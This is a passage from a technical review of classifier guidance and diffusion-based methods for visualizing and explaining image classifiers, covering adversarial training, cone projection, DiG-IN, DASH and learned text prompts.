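Ordinary training rewards a classifier for correct probabilities on the training images, which does little to constrain its gradients. Kawar and colleagues reproduce a short proof of this. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to the logits of all classes leaves every probability unchanged, because the softmax cancels it, but changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g(x)$, which can be anything. This is a problem for guidance by a raw logit, but not for guidance by a log-probability, which Kawar and colleagues use, because $g$ cancels there too.

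Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, construct a failure that does affect log-probabilities. Their inputs are lists of 50 random numbers, and the true probability of the target class depends only on the first number, $x_1$:

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = 0.5 + 0.3\tanh(x_1).$$

Wherever this probability is below 0.7, their flawed classifier multiplies it by $1 + \tfrac1n \sin(n x_1)$. With $n = 1{,}000$, this ripple changes the probability by at most a thousandth of its value. But it adds about $\cos(n x_1)$ to the slope of the log-probability, a term that swings between $-1$ and $1$ however large $n$ is. Near $x_1 = 0$ the true slope is 0.6, so the ripple often reverses the direction of guidance.

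As $n$ rose from 10 to 1,000, the classifier's divergence from the true probabilities fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of its guidance stayed at about 0.34. With a taller ripple, of height $1/\sqrt n$, the probabilities still became more accurate, but the guidance error grew from about 4 to about 300.

Sahu and colleagues also prove that if a classifier is smooth enough and its divergence from the true probabilities is $\varepsilon^2$, the squared guidance error is at most roughly proportional to $d\,\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of input values. They concede that typical deep networks may not meet one of their smoothness conditions, so the theorem gives a reason to prefer smooth classifiers but doesn't guarantee the bound for any particular classifier.

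Averaging over noise is one way to make a classifier smoother. Shen and colleagues prove that if a loss lies between 0 and $C$, its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a slope of at most about $0.8\,C/\sigma$, no matter how jagged the original loss is. This helps explain why classifiers trained on noisy images guide better. Shen and colleagues also started from random backgrounds and followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps, without any diffusion model. The gradients of a noise-trained classifier produced an image resembling the target, a cock or a goldfinch. Those of an ordinary ResNet-50 did not, although the target's colour and shape began to appear when they averaged the gradients over ten random alterations of the image.

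Ma and colleagues smooth the network itself. They replace ReLU, the activation function that sets negative inputs to zero, with Softplus, $\tfrac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta x})$, whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. Lower values of $\beta$ make the function smoother, and they also brought the classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy. The replacement slightly changes the classifier under study, which is a drawback for interpretation.

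Overconfidence also weakens class guidance late in denoising. According to *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025), ordinary classifiers often become almost certain of the class too early, which leaves the remaining steps with almost no guidance.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the best-known way to make a classifier resist small worst-case changes to the image. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that solve

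$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change $\delta$. For each training image, an inner loop moves the pixels a few steps in the direction that raises the loss and pulls the result back whenever the total change exceeds $\epsilon$. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

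If the gradient stays roughly constant over this small distance, the worst change of length $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert$, so adversarial training acts much like a penalty on the length of the gradient. In the earlier example of an image with 150,528 numbers, changing any one of them by 0.01 moved an activation by 0.0001. The gradient there has a length of about 3.9, so a change of length 0.5 can move the activation by about 1.9, even though it alters each number by only 0.0013. Adversarial training penalizes such steep directions. A ripple much finer than $\epsilon$, like the one in the counterexample, could in principle remain, because it hardly changes the loss anywhere.

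In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues noticed that adversarial training has a side effect. The trained classifier's input gradients highlight things that people recognize, and following these gradients for long enough draws features of the target class into the image. Researchers call them perceptually aligned gradients. The usual test is to change an image a lot in favour of some class and see whether the class appears. With an ordinary classifier, the same procedure adds meaningless patterns. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) also use this test in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*

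### Why robust classifiers have recognizable gradients

One explanation is that adversarial training discourages a classifier from using weak statistical cues that a tiny change could reverse, so it relies on stronger cues that people also use, such as shapes and markings. This is plausible, but it doesn't predict how much robustness is needed or when the effect should disappear.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) give a more precise account. Natural images form a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel combinations. A small change to an image can keep it on this surface, such as a slightly wider beak, or move it off, such as added static. A classifier has off-manifold robustness if it responds less to changes that move an image off the surface than to changes that keep it on.

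For small random noise, this property and the direction of the gradient turn out to be the same thing. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction changes the output $f$ by a mean squared amount of $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. If only the part of the noise that leaves the surface acts on the image, the amount is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}} f\rVert^2$, where $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$ is the part of the gradient that points off the surface. The share of the sensitivity that lies off the manifold is therefore

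$$\rho = \frac{\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}} f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}.$$

If a gradient has a component of 3 along the surface and 4 away from it, $\rho$ is $16/25$, or 64%. Reducing the component away from the surface to 1 lowers $\rho$ to 10%, and the gradient then mostly describes a change from one natural image to another.

Adversarial training is not defined in terms of the surface, so it is not obvious why it should reduce one component more than the other. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier has to respond to some changes along the surface, since these distinguish a cat from a dog. Suppressing that response therefore lowers accuracy, while the response to static can be suppressed without losing accuracy on natural images. They tested this with small ResNets on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, using three robust training methods. As they strengthened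 the robustness term, sensitivity off the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed about constant. When they strengthened it further, sensitivity along the surface fell too and accuracy dropped steeply.

They measured perceptual alignment by how similar the classifiers' gradients looked to the score of a diffusion model. The similarity was highest at intermediate robustness and declined when the classifiers became too robust, as the theory predicts. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training leads to off-manifold robustness.

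If a robust classifier's gradient resembles a diffusion model's score, the two pull the image in similar directions, which makes it harder to tell which of them added a feature. A recognizable gradient may also highlight the background. According to the theory, an ideal classifier's gradients cover whatever helps to predict the label, and Srinivas and colleagues point out that the background does help when there are many diverse classes.

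### From aligned gradients to robustness

Ganz and colleagues asked whether the connection also runs the other way. They trained classifiers to have recognizable gradients without ever showing them an adversarial example. Their training loss adds a penalty of $1 - \cos\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the classifier's gradient and a target gradient. The best target gradients came from diffusion models, by rearranging Bayes' rule:

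$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y \mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t \mid y) - \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t).$$

A diffusion model that can run with or without a class label supplies both terms on the right. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with and without an attack that could change the image by a length of up to 0.5.

| Training | ResNet-18, no attack | ResNet-18, attack | ViT, no attack | ViT, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
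| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 0.9% |
| Aligned gradients | 78.6% | 55.4% | 85.8% | 61.0% |
| Adversarial | 86.8% | 60.8% | 72.8% | 43.0% |

Even crude target gradients, which pointed from each image towards the average image of a class, raised the ResNet's accuracy under attack to 47%. Stronger alignment penalties made the gradients more recognizable and the classifier more robust. On STL, a small collection of larger photographs, the method reached 66% accuracy under attack, compared with 46% for adversarial training. These results are fairly strong evidence that alignment causes robustness, at least on small images with up to 100 classes. However, aligning the gradients lowered the ResNet's accuracy on unaltered images by 15 percentage points.

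### Guiding ImageNet diffusion with a robust classifier

Kawar and colleagues used a robust classifier to guide diffusion on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. They trained it on noisy images, which they also attacked with changes of length up to 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as it fooled the classifier, since a full attack on top of heavy noise would have made the images too hard to learn from early in training. They compared it with Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier, which has the same architecture and was trained on noisy images without attacks.

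| Guidance | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust noise-trained classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones. The robust classifier worked best at a guidance scale of 1, the value that Bayes' rule gives, and the other classifier worked best at 0.5. Some of the difference in their precision and recall comes from using different scales. When both used a scale of 1, the robust classifier had higher precision (0.82 against 0.80) and higher recall (0.56 against 0.53).

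Kawar and colleagues also showed people 200 pairs of images, each pair made from the same starting noise and for the same class, and asked which image was more realistic and better matched the description. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's image, 32.4% the other image, and the rest had no preference. Among people who chose a side, the majority preferred the robust classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the other image in 31.5%.

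The improvement is modest, probably because the baseline was already strong. Training on noise had smoothed the other classifier's gradients, and the diffusion model also received the class label, so it could generate images of the class without guidance.

Part of their theoretical case for robust classifiers is weaker than the results. They argue that adversarial training rules out arbitrary changes to the gradients, such as those in the proof above, because the attack depends on the gradients, so changing them would change the loss. But adding the same function to every logit leaves the loss unchanged on every image, including attacked ones, so the attack would find the same altered images. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) repeats the argument when applying robust guidance to flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models. The penalty on steep gradients is a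 better reason to expect robust classifiers to guide well.

### Cone projection

Robust classifiers are of limited use for interpretation because they are usually not the ones people want to understand. Robust ImageNet classifiers are also less accurate than the best ordinary ones. Augustin and colleagues therefore combine the gradients of a robust classifier and an ordinary one, a method they call cone projection. They use it to make visual counterfactuals, which are realistic, minimally changed versions of a photograph that the ordinary classifier assigns to another class.

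Let $v$ be the gradient of the target classifier, the one to be explained, and $w$ the gradient of a robust classifier for the same class. Both pass through the clean estimate. If the angle $\theta$ between them is at most 30°, the method uses $w$ unchanged. Otherwise it first removes from $w$ the part that is parallel to $v$, which leaves $w_\perp$, and forms a vector of length 1 that lies exactly 30° from $v$:

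$$u = \cos 30° \,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert} + \sin 30° \,\frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp\rVert}.$$

The result is $\langle u, w\rangle\, u$, where $\langle u, w\rangle$ is the inner product. A later step divides this vector by its length, so only its direction affects the image.

If the two gradients are orthogonal, $w_\perp$ equals $w$, and the result points along 0.87 times the target classifier's direction plus 0.50 times the robust classifier's. The two parts contribute 75% and 25% of the squared length. This case is probably typical, because a 256-by-256 color image has 196,608 values, and two unrelated directions in that many dimensions are usually within about a tenth of a degree of a right angle.

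The formula printed by Augustin and colleagues does not guarantee a direction in which the target classifier's log-probability rises, although they state that the result is always such a direction. The inner product $\langle u, w\rangle$ equals $\lVert w\rVert \cos(\theta - 30°)$, which is negative when the two gradients are more than 120° apart. The result then points away from $u$, and dividing by the length does not reverse it.

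| Angle between the gradients | $\cos(\theta - 30°)$ | Angle between the result and the target classifier's gradient | Effect of a small step on the target's log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | not used | 20° | Rises |
| 60° | 0.87 | 30° | Rises |
| 90° | 0.50 | 30° | Rises |
| 120° | 0 | no direction | None |
| 150° | −0.50 | 150° | Falls |

Using $u$ itself would fix this problem. The problem is unlikely to matter much in practice, because two classifiers that both recognize a class should rarely have such strongly opposed gradients.

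### Whose features become visible

A more serious problem is that the recognizable part of the image may come from the robust classifier. Because $w_\perp$ is perpendicular to the target classifier's gradient, a small step along it doesn't change the target classifier's log-probability to first order. In the orthogonal case, a quarter of the squared length lies along $w_\perp$. The other three quarters lie along the target classifier's gradient, which hardly changed the ladybug when used alone.

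In their own test of different cone angles, Augustin and colleagues also found that class features appeared as the robust classifier's share grew. With a ConvNeXt, an accurate convolutional network, as the target, angles of 15° or less often produced no features of the class, while all the images showed them from 30° upwards. For orthogonal gradients, the robust classifier's share of the squared length is 7% at 15°, 25% at 30° and 59% at 50°. The researchers chose 30° because it was enough to make features visible while staying fairly close to the target classifier's gradient.

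They also report two results that suggest a larger role for the target classifier. When they swapped the robust classifier for one of two others with different architectures, the images changed only about as much as they did between random seeds. This could be because the target classifier determined the content, because the diffusion model determined most of the details, or because all three robust classifiers had learned similar features, which is quite possible since they had the same kind of robust training.

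For the class "granny smith", guidance from the robust classifier alone added text to the apples, apparently because the classifier had learned to associate writing with this class. The text did not appear when the same robust classifier served as the helper for a Swin transformer or a ConvNeXt. The target classifier can therefore affect which of the helper's features end up in the image. However, this is a single class, and the text might also have disappeared because the helper's influence was weaker.

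An image made with cone projection is better evidence about features the two classifiers share than about features only the target classifier uses. If the target classifier relies on something the robust one ignores, only the noisy gradient can add it to the image.

The method also needs a robust classifier that knows the same classes. A hidden unit of the target classifier generally has no counterpart in another network, so cone projection cannot visualize it. The extra network raised the time for six images from three to five minutes on one graphics card. Augustin and colleagues suggest looking for a different way to clean up the gradient. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) still uses robust (adversarially trained) networks, to measure how far apart two images are perceptually, so another network again influences what the explanation looks like.

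### Stabilizing the gradient without a second classifier

Vaeth and colleagues use only the gradients of the classifier under study. They first measured how much these gradients change between neighbouring noise levels:

$$S_g = \frac{\lVert \nabla f(x_t) - \nabla f(x_{t-1})\rVert}{\lVert x_t - x_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

Both noisy images come from the same photograph and the same noise, mixed in slightly different proportions, so a high value means the guidance changes abruptly even though the image barely does. A similar measure compares the classifier's logits. On both measures, an ordinary classifier was far more sensitive than one trained on noisy images. Applying the ordinary classifier to clean estimates made its gradients much more stable, but still less stable than the noise-trained classifier's.

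They therefore replace each gradient $g_k$ with a moving average over the denoising steps:

$$m_k = 0.99\, m_{k-1} + 0.01\, g_k.$$

The average starts at zero. If every gradient were the same, the average would reach 1% of the gradient's length after one step, 63% after 100 steps and 98% after 400. Guidance is therefore very weak at first. Vaeth and colleagues intend this, because the earliest estimates contain little information about the image, but it also means the guidance scale has to be large. Their best scale for one set of faces was 150.

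With averaging, the gradients became about as stable as those of the noise-trained classifier, especially at lower noise levels. Averaging almost guarantees this stability, because each new gradient moves the average by only 1% of the difference between them. A gradient that always pointed in the same wrong direction would have a perfect $S_g$ of zero, so the generated images are better evidence of whether the gradients are useful.

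One experiment used a diffusion model trained on pictures of three kinds of sports balls to generate baseballs. The classifier recognized 30% of the images as baseballs without guidance and 91% with stabilized guidance. The same classifier provided the guidance, so adversarial noise could have inflated the second figure. But the FID relative to real pictures of baseballs also fell, from 155 to 18.5, and adversarial noise alone would be unlikely to cause that. On faces from the CelebA collection, guidance towards "female" gave an FID of 13.9 relative to real pictures of the class, a better score than with guidance by the noise-trained classifier. Guidance with neither clean estimates nor averaging failed on both collections.

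Because the method uses no helper, any class-specific feature in these images must come from the classifier under study or from the diffusion model. The procedure also doesn't require a class, so it could work for hidden units too. So far, Vaeth and colleagues have tested only MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, on problems with two or three classes. It is not yet known whether averaging would be enough for a large transformer with 1,000 classes.

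## Optimizing the starting noise and conditioning of a diffusion model

Step-by-step guidance has to score an image before it is finished, and a one-step estimate of the finished image can be a poor substitute. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) shows that for the prompt "A kangaroo in a field", a single denoising step from pure noise gives a picture quite unlike the one Stable Diffusion produces in 50 steps. The paper's method, DOODL, lets the diffusion model finish the image, scores it with the classifier, and uses the gradient to change the starting noise. The model then generates the whole image again from the new noise.

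DOODL is meant to make better pictures and changes only the starting noise. In *DiG-IN*, Augustin and colleagues also change the conditioning, and they use the images to study classifiers.

### The sampler as a function

Because DDIM is deterministic, its inputs fix the image completely. In Stable Diffusion there are three of them: the starting latent $z_T$, which consists of 16,384 random numbers; the conditioning $C$; and the null-text $\varnothing$, which is the encoded empty prompt that classifier-free guidance uses. Normally $C$ and $\varnothing$ stay the same throughout denoising. DiG-IN gives every step $t$ its own copies, $C_t$ and $\varnothing_t$, and optimizes all of them together with $z_T$:

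$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)} \; L\Big(\mathcal{D}\big(z_0(z_T, (C_t), (\varnothing_t))\big)\Big).$$

Here $z_0(\cdot)$ is the entire denoising process, $\mathcal{D}$ is the decoder, and $L$ is any differentiable function of the classifier's response. For visualizing a neuron, $L$ is the neuron's activation. The same framework can maximize the disagreement between two classifiers or, with an added distance term, produce visual counterfactuals.

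The search runs as follows:

1. Draw random noise $z_T$, encode a starting prompt, and copy the two text encodings to every step.
2. Run all the DDIM steps and decode the result.
3. Run the classifier on the finished image and compute $L$.
4. Backpropagate from $L$ through the classifier, the decoder and every denoising step to all the inputs.
5. Change the inputs slightly in the direction that raises $L$, and return to step 2.

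The separate copies give the search finer control. For example, changing the late copies can alter a texture without affecting the layout, which the early steps have already determined.

The search space is large. Each text encoding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 consists of 77 vectors of 768 numbers. With 25 denoising steps, there are about 2.97 million free numbers, almost four times as many as the 786,432 colour values in the finished 512-by-512 image. The images look natural because every change has to pass through the denoising network, not because the search has few variables.

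The step sizes also restrict the search. In their experiments on classifier disagreement, Augustin and colleagues made 15 updates with Adam, an optimizer that typically changes each number by about the step size or less per update. They used a step size of 0.025 for the text encodings and 0.00025 for the noise. In total, a number in the text encodings can therefore move by roughly 0.4, but a noise value, drawn with a standard deviation of 1, can move by only about 0.004. Small coordinated changes to the noise can still matter, but these settings mostly change the conditioning and leave the noise almost as it was drawn.

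### Backpropagating through every step

Computing the gradient by backpropagation requires the denoising network's intermediate values at every step. Wallace and colleagues estimate that storing them for 50 steps would take nearly a terabyte of memory, or about 20 gigabytes per step.

DiG-IN avoids this with gradient checkpointing. During the forward pass, the program stores only the latent that each step passes to the next. During the backward pass, it works through the steps in reverse order. It reruns each step from its stored latent, computes the gradients for that step's inputs, and then discards the intermediate values. The gradient is exact, and the program holds the denoising network's intermediate values for only one step at a time. The 25 stored latents add less than two megabytes.

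This optimization takes much more computation than ordinary sampling. Classifier-free guidance needs two noise predictions per step, so an ordinary 25-step image takes 50 runs of the denoising network. Fifteen updates take 750 runs, another 750 because checkpointing repeats each one, and 750 backward passes. Augustin and colleagues list the extra computation as a drawback and suggest using distilled diffusion models, which need only one to eight steps.

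Other methods try to reduce the memory or computation required. DOODL uses a sampler called EDICT, which denoises two linked latents in alternation so that each step can be exactly undone. In principle, this lets the program reconstruct the intermediate states instead of storing them. But *DITTO* (2024), which optimizes the starting noise of a music generator, points out that DOODL's official code uses checkpointing anyway, and that the second latent doubles the number of network runs. *AdjointDPM* (2023) treats denoising as a continuous process and solves a companion equation backwards, which keeps memory constant for gradients with respect to the noise, the text encodings and even the network's weights. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) backpropagates through a shortcut in the sampler instead of the full sampling process. It did better than both AdjointDPM and DOODL at editing images to match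 text prompts, so an exact gradient may not be worth the extra memory and computation.

### What changes when the image is finished

The classifier scores a finished image rather than a blurry overlay of a dog and a cat. Wallace and colleagues tested how much this matters with classifiers not trained on noisy images, for bird species, dog breeds and aircraft models. They measured the change in FID between generated and real pictures of each class relative to unguided Stable Diffusion, so negative numbers are improvements.

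| Classifier | Gradient from the finished image | Gradient from the one-step clean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | −3.2% | +6.1% |
| Dogs | −5.3% | +0.27% |
| Aircraft | −0.4% | +13.7% |

The gains are small, but guidance with the clean estimate made the images worse in all three cases.

However, the objective no longer weighs the activation against the image prior $p(x)$. For a neuron, DiG-IN maximizes only the activation, with no penalty for noise that a random draw would almost never produce or for text encodings that correspond to no text. The prior influences the result only because the denoising network makes the image and the search stops early. The step sizes and the number of updates therefore largely control the balance between activation and prior, which the guidance scale controls in guided sampling.

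DOODL explicitly constrains the noise by rescaling it to its original length after every update. A list of 16,384 independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 almost always has a length within 2 or 3 of 128, so a diffusion model isn't trained on starting noise of any other length. Each update also clips large gradient values and adds a little random noise to make the images more stable and realistic.

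The search can still produce adversarial patterns. Augustin and colleagues expect few of them, because other researchers have used diffusion models to remove adversarial noise from images. An ordinary classifier applied to a diffusion model's output should therefore behave somewhat like a robust one. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because in those defences the attacker alters the image before denoising, whereas here the search controls the conditioning of every denoising step.

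They therefore also smooth the objective by cutting random crops from the finished image, adding a little noise to each and averaging the loss. In one example, they computed a vision transformer's gradient for turning a photograph of a house finch into a goldfinch. The gradient was noisy and not located on the bird until they averaged it over 32 crops, which concentrated it there. Adding slight noise to the crops helped further, but strong noise made the gradient too coarse to use.

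A harder problem is that the search is non-convex. The objective has many separate peaks, and following the gradient usually leads to one near the starting point. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a search that starts from a picture of a cat will probably find a cat that activates the neuron more strongly, and may never produce a car. The starting prompt therefore affects what the visualization shows.

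### From top photographs to a starting prompt

Augustin and colleagues choose the prompt automatically. They visualize neurons in the last layer before the class logits of a SE-ResNet-D 152, a 152-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they find the five training photographs with the highest activation and use CogAgent, a model that answers questions about images, to list the most important objects in them. Stable Diffusion then generates eight images of each object from the prompt "a photograph of a [object]". The prompt whose images activate the neuron most on average provides the starting conditioning for maximizing the activation.

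Their main example is a group of four neurons that all respond to some kind of water. The table gives each neuron's average activation on the images made for it and the highest average among the other three neurons on the same images.

| Neuron | Its own average activation | Highest average among the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 319 | 18.02 | 1.44 |
| 373 | 17.56 | 0.35 |
| 494 | 18.21 | 2.67 |
| 798 | 12.66 | 1.27 |

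So each neuron responds to one type of water and hardly responds to the types that excite the others. Augustin and colleagues found the same pattern in four neurons for reddish sand and four for leaves. One sand neuron responds to piles and another to larger chunks, while the leaf neurons' preferences range from yellow leaves on the ground to green ones in bushes. In these two groups, no neuron averaged more than 3.74 on images made for another. Some difference is expected because the search raises only one neuron's activation at a time, but a general water detector would respond to all four sets of images.

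### The prompt's contribution and the optimizer's

Augustin and colleagues also compared optimized images with top training photographs and with images that Stable Diffusion made from the starting prompt alone. They show two examples for each of three neurons:

| Neuron and starting prompt | Training photograph | Prompt alone | After optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 494, "water" | 7.95 | 0.02 | 17.61 |
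| 494, "water" | 7.24 | 2.12 | 16.42 |
| 798, "water" | 5.84 | 0.81 | 10.66 |
| 798, "water" | 5.31 | 0.35 | 12.83 |
| 90, "hill" | 7.57 | 0.23 | 7.90 |
| 90, "hill" | 5.89 | 2.51 | 15.13 |

The prompt supplies the general subject but hardly activates the neurons. Neurons 494 and 798 are the most informative pair, because both searches started from the word "water", yet each produced images that excite its target neuron and not the other. The shared prompt can't explain that difference. Random starting noise makes individual images differ, but it would not make them consistently excite the right neuron. The specific kind of water, to the extent that people can see it in the images, must therefore come from the classifier's gradient.

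The presence of water in the images is weaker evidence about the neuron, because the method took the word from photographs. The photographs also limit what the method can find. If the top five leave out something that excites the neuron, the search will probably miss it too. Augustin and colleagues say that they visualize one concept per neuron and do not aim for a complete list. A list of objects is also an awkward starting point for a neuron that responds to blur, lighting or a pattern that occurs on many different objects. Starting the search for the same neuron from several unrelated prompts would be a good test of how much the starting prompt matters.

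The optimized images activate the neurons more strongly than any training photograph. For 16 further neurons, the average activation of the generated images was between 1.03 and 2.09 times the highest value in the training set, with a median of 1.65. Augustin and colleagues count this as a success, but there are two possible explanations. One is that the feature fills more of the image, which raises the activation because the last layer of this network averages each feature over all positions. If water fills 40% of a photograph and produces a local activation of 18, the average is 7.2, and an image completely filled with the same water would reach 18 without containing anything unnatural. The other is that part of the extra activation comes from subtle patterns that no photograph contains. The activations aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, because the network under study also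 scores the images.

### Failures that come from the diffusion model

Some of what appears in the images clearly comes from the diffusion model rather than the classifier. The visualization of neuron 73 contains the malformed hands and feet typical of Stable Diffusion, and a viewer who didn't know this weakness might take them for part of what the neuron detects. This neuron's images also exceeded the training maximum by the smallest margin, 6.93 against 6.71.

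Augustin and colleagues warn that the search may miss a concept that Stable Diffusion has not learned, although they did not find such a case in their evaluations. They did find a case where it had not learned the word. When they tried to turn a photograph of a Welsh springer spaniel into a Clumber spaniel, Stable Diffusion did not associate "Clumber" with a dog and generated a person. Optimization restored the photograph's background but not the dog, and the classifier gave the target class a probability of only 3%. They think the encoding of "Clumber" was too far from one that would produce the breed for a few updates to reach it. The equivalent for a neuron would be a starting prompt that names the wrong thing, and the resulting image might still look natural.

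### Larger models and other targets

The same researchers later used a cheaper version of the search on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, look for pictures on which such a model reports an object that isn't there. They optimize the conditioning $C$ of a distilled diffusion model that generates an image $q(C)$ in a single step, so the gradient passes through one denoising step instead of 25. The loss is

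$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{"Yes"} \mid q(C)) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object} \mid q(C))\big).$$

The first term rewards a "Yes" answer to the question of whether the object is visible. The second uses a separate object detector to keep the search from simply producing images that contain the object.

DASH also gives better evidence of what optimization adds to a prompt, because it has one version with optimization and one without. In both, a language model writes 50 prompts per object that might mislead the model under study. One version uses the prompts directly to search a web-scale collection for real photographs. The other first turns the prompts into optimized images, then searches for photographs similar to those images. DASH then counts, across 380 kinds of object, the clusters of similar photographs that make the model under study wrongly answer "Yes".

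| Model under study | Clusters from prompts alone | Clusters after optimization |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 1,892 | 3,895 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 3,632 | 4,632 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 2,001 | 3,229 |

The photographs found through optimization were also further in meaning from the original prompts. For "leopard", they included pictures of beads, which hardly anyone would have thought to try. Because the photographs are real, adversarial patterns in the generated images can't explain the errors. However, some of the advantage may come from searching with an image instead of text. Augustin and colleagues note that a text search can miss the right pictures even when the prompt describes a real weakness.

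DASH optimizes a model's answer rather than a hidden unit. *DEXTER* (2025) maximizes neurons in a classifier's intermediate layers, but it does this by searching for a text prompt and changes nothing else in the diffusion process. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) optimizes a latent to visualize features inside a diffusion model itself. It starts from an image already steered towards the feature, so it too needs a good starting point.

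DiG-IN's visualizations of individual neurons come from a convolutional network with about 67 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Augustin and colleagues have also applied the framework to class probabilities of EVA02-L, a much larger vision transformer with 90% accuracy on ImageNet, so there is no technical obstacle to using it on such a model. However, the images for the water, sand and leaf neurons don't show whether the hidden units of large transformers would give equally distinct images.

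## Learning text prompts by gradient

DiG-IN adjusts almost three million numbers to produce one image. A much smaller search changes only the prompt of a text-to-image model, keeping the model's weights fixed and choosing the starting noise at random. A single prompt vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has only 768 numbers, so the search has little room to build up adversarial patterns, and every image is one the diffusion model can produce from some prompt. The same prompt also gives a different image for each starting noise, so people can see what the images have in common. If the prompt consists of real words, the prompt alone may even explain the unit.

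### Soft prompts for classes and hidden units

A text encoder normally looks up a fixed vector for each word or word fragment. A soft prompt replaces some of these with vectors that an optimizer can set to any values, while a hard prompt consists only of real words. *Diffexplainer* (Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues, 2024) learns soft prompts for both classes and hidden units.

Let $G(z,t)$ be the image that the diffusion model produces from starting noise $z$ and prompt $t$. For a class $c$, DiffExplainer looks for

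$$t^* = \arg\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log p(c \mid G(z,t))\big],$$

and for a hidden unit with activation $a$, it looks for

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \mathbb{E}_z\big[a(G(z,t))\big].$$

The average $\mathbb{E}_z$ is taken over random starting noise. Each update draws new noise, because a prompt fitted to a single noise pattern can no longer produce varied images. As in DiG-IN, the objective has no penalty for unnatural images, and the gradient passes back through every denoising step. Here it then continues through the text encoder to the prompt. To keep the computation manageable, Pennisi and colleagues use a latent consistency model, a faster kind of diffusion model that needs fewer than 10 steps.

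Part of the prompt can stay fixed. Starting the prompt with "A texture of" or "A shape of" produces textures or shapes that raise the class score. However, the diffusion model would draw a texture after "A texture of" even if the classifier responded mainly to something else.

On CaffeNet, the prompt for "bee" moved towards "flower" and produced flowers without a bee. The images for "dog sled" showed dogs, snow and trees but no sled, those for "flagpole" showed the US flag, and an image for "ostrich" emphasized the bird's legs. The GAN-based search from 2016 did produce bees for "bee". Pennisi and colleagues conclude that the GAN hides such biases because it can only produce images like those it was trained on. The flower images are good evidence that CaffeNet can classify an image as "bee" when it contains no bee. They don't show that CaffeNet ignores bees, because the search finds one pattern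 that is enough to produce the classification, and others might work just as well.

The same approach applied to a robust ResNet-50 produced a wood pattern for "padlock". Pennisi and colleagues also visualized this network's hidden units using Salient ImageNet, where people labelled the five most important penultimate-layer neurons of each class as core or spurious. For each neuron, they learned a prompt that raised both the neuron's activation and the probability of the class. They then generated 10 images and used segmentation models to measure how much of each image the class's object covered. If the average share was below a threshold, they counted the neuron as spurious. For "marmot", two neurons produced rocks and three produced marmots, consistent with the labels.

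Across 90 classes, agreement with the labels was high when all five neurons were core or all five were spurious, and exceeded 80% for animals. It fell to around 50% for classes with a mixture, about what guessing between two labels would achieve. Pennisi and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which people had based on heatmaps and altered photographs. But the class term in the objective could also be the cause, because it is the same for all five neurons and so pulls their images towards the same content. A method that tends to give all five neurons the same label would agree well with the human labels only when those are also all the same.

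Zhou and colleagues guided diffusion with one DINOv3 feature and, as a second objective, a CLIP score for a fixed text. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 across four images, but their content changed markedly as they matched the text more closely.

Pennisi and colleagues also showed 100 computer science graduate students photographs in which the region important to a neuron was highlighted. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much generated images resembled this region. DiffExplainer's images averaged 3.08, while images from feature attack, which alters an input image to raise the neuron's activation, averaged 2.40. DiffExplainer's average is near the middle of the scale, which suggests that the resemblance was often only partial.

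The main drawback of soft prompts is that people can't read them, since the learned vectors need not match any words. Someone still has to interpret the images. Unconstrained vectors can also make the diffusion model produce images unlike any from a normal prompt. According to *DEXTER*, DiffExplainer's images of hidden units often lack realism and turn into abstract patterns, so a small search space doesn't guarantee natural images. The results also depend on the random seed, and some searches get stuck and produce unclear images.

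### From free vectors to real words

Words are hard to learn by gradient because they are discrete. Moving the vector for "flower" slightly towards "bee" gives a vector that matches neither word. In *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) identify the lookup that turns words into vectors as one obstacle and backpropagation through all the denoising steps as another. They replace the full text gradient with a shortcut that needs constant memory and time.

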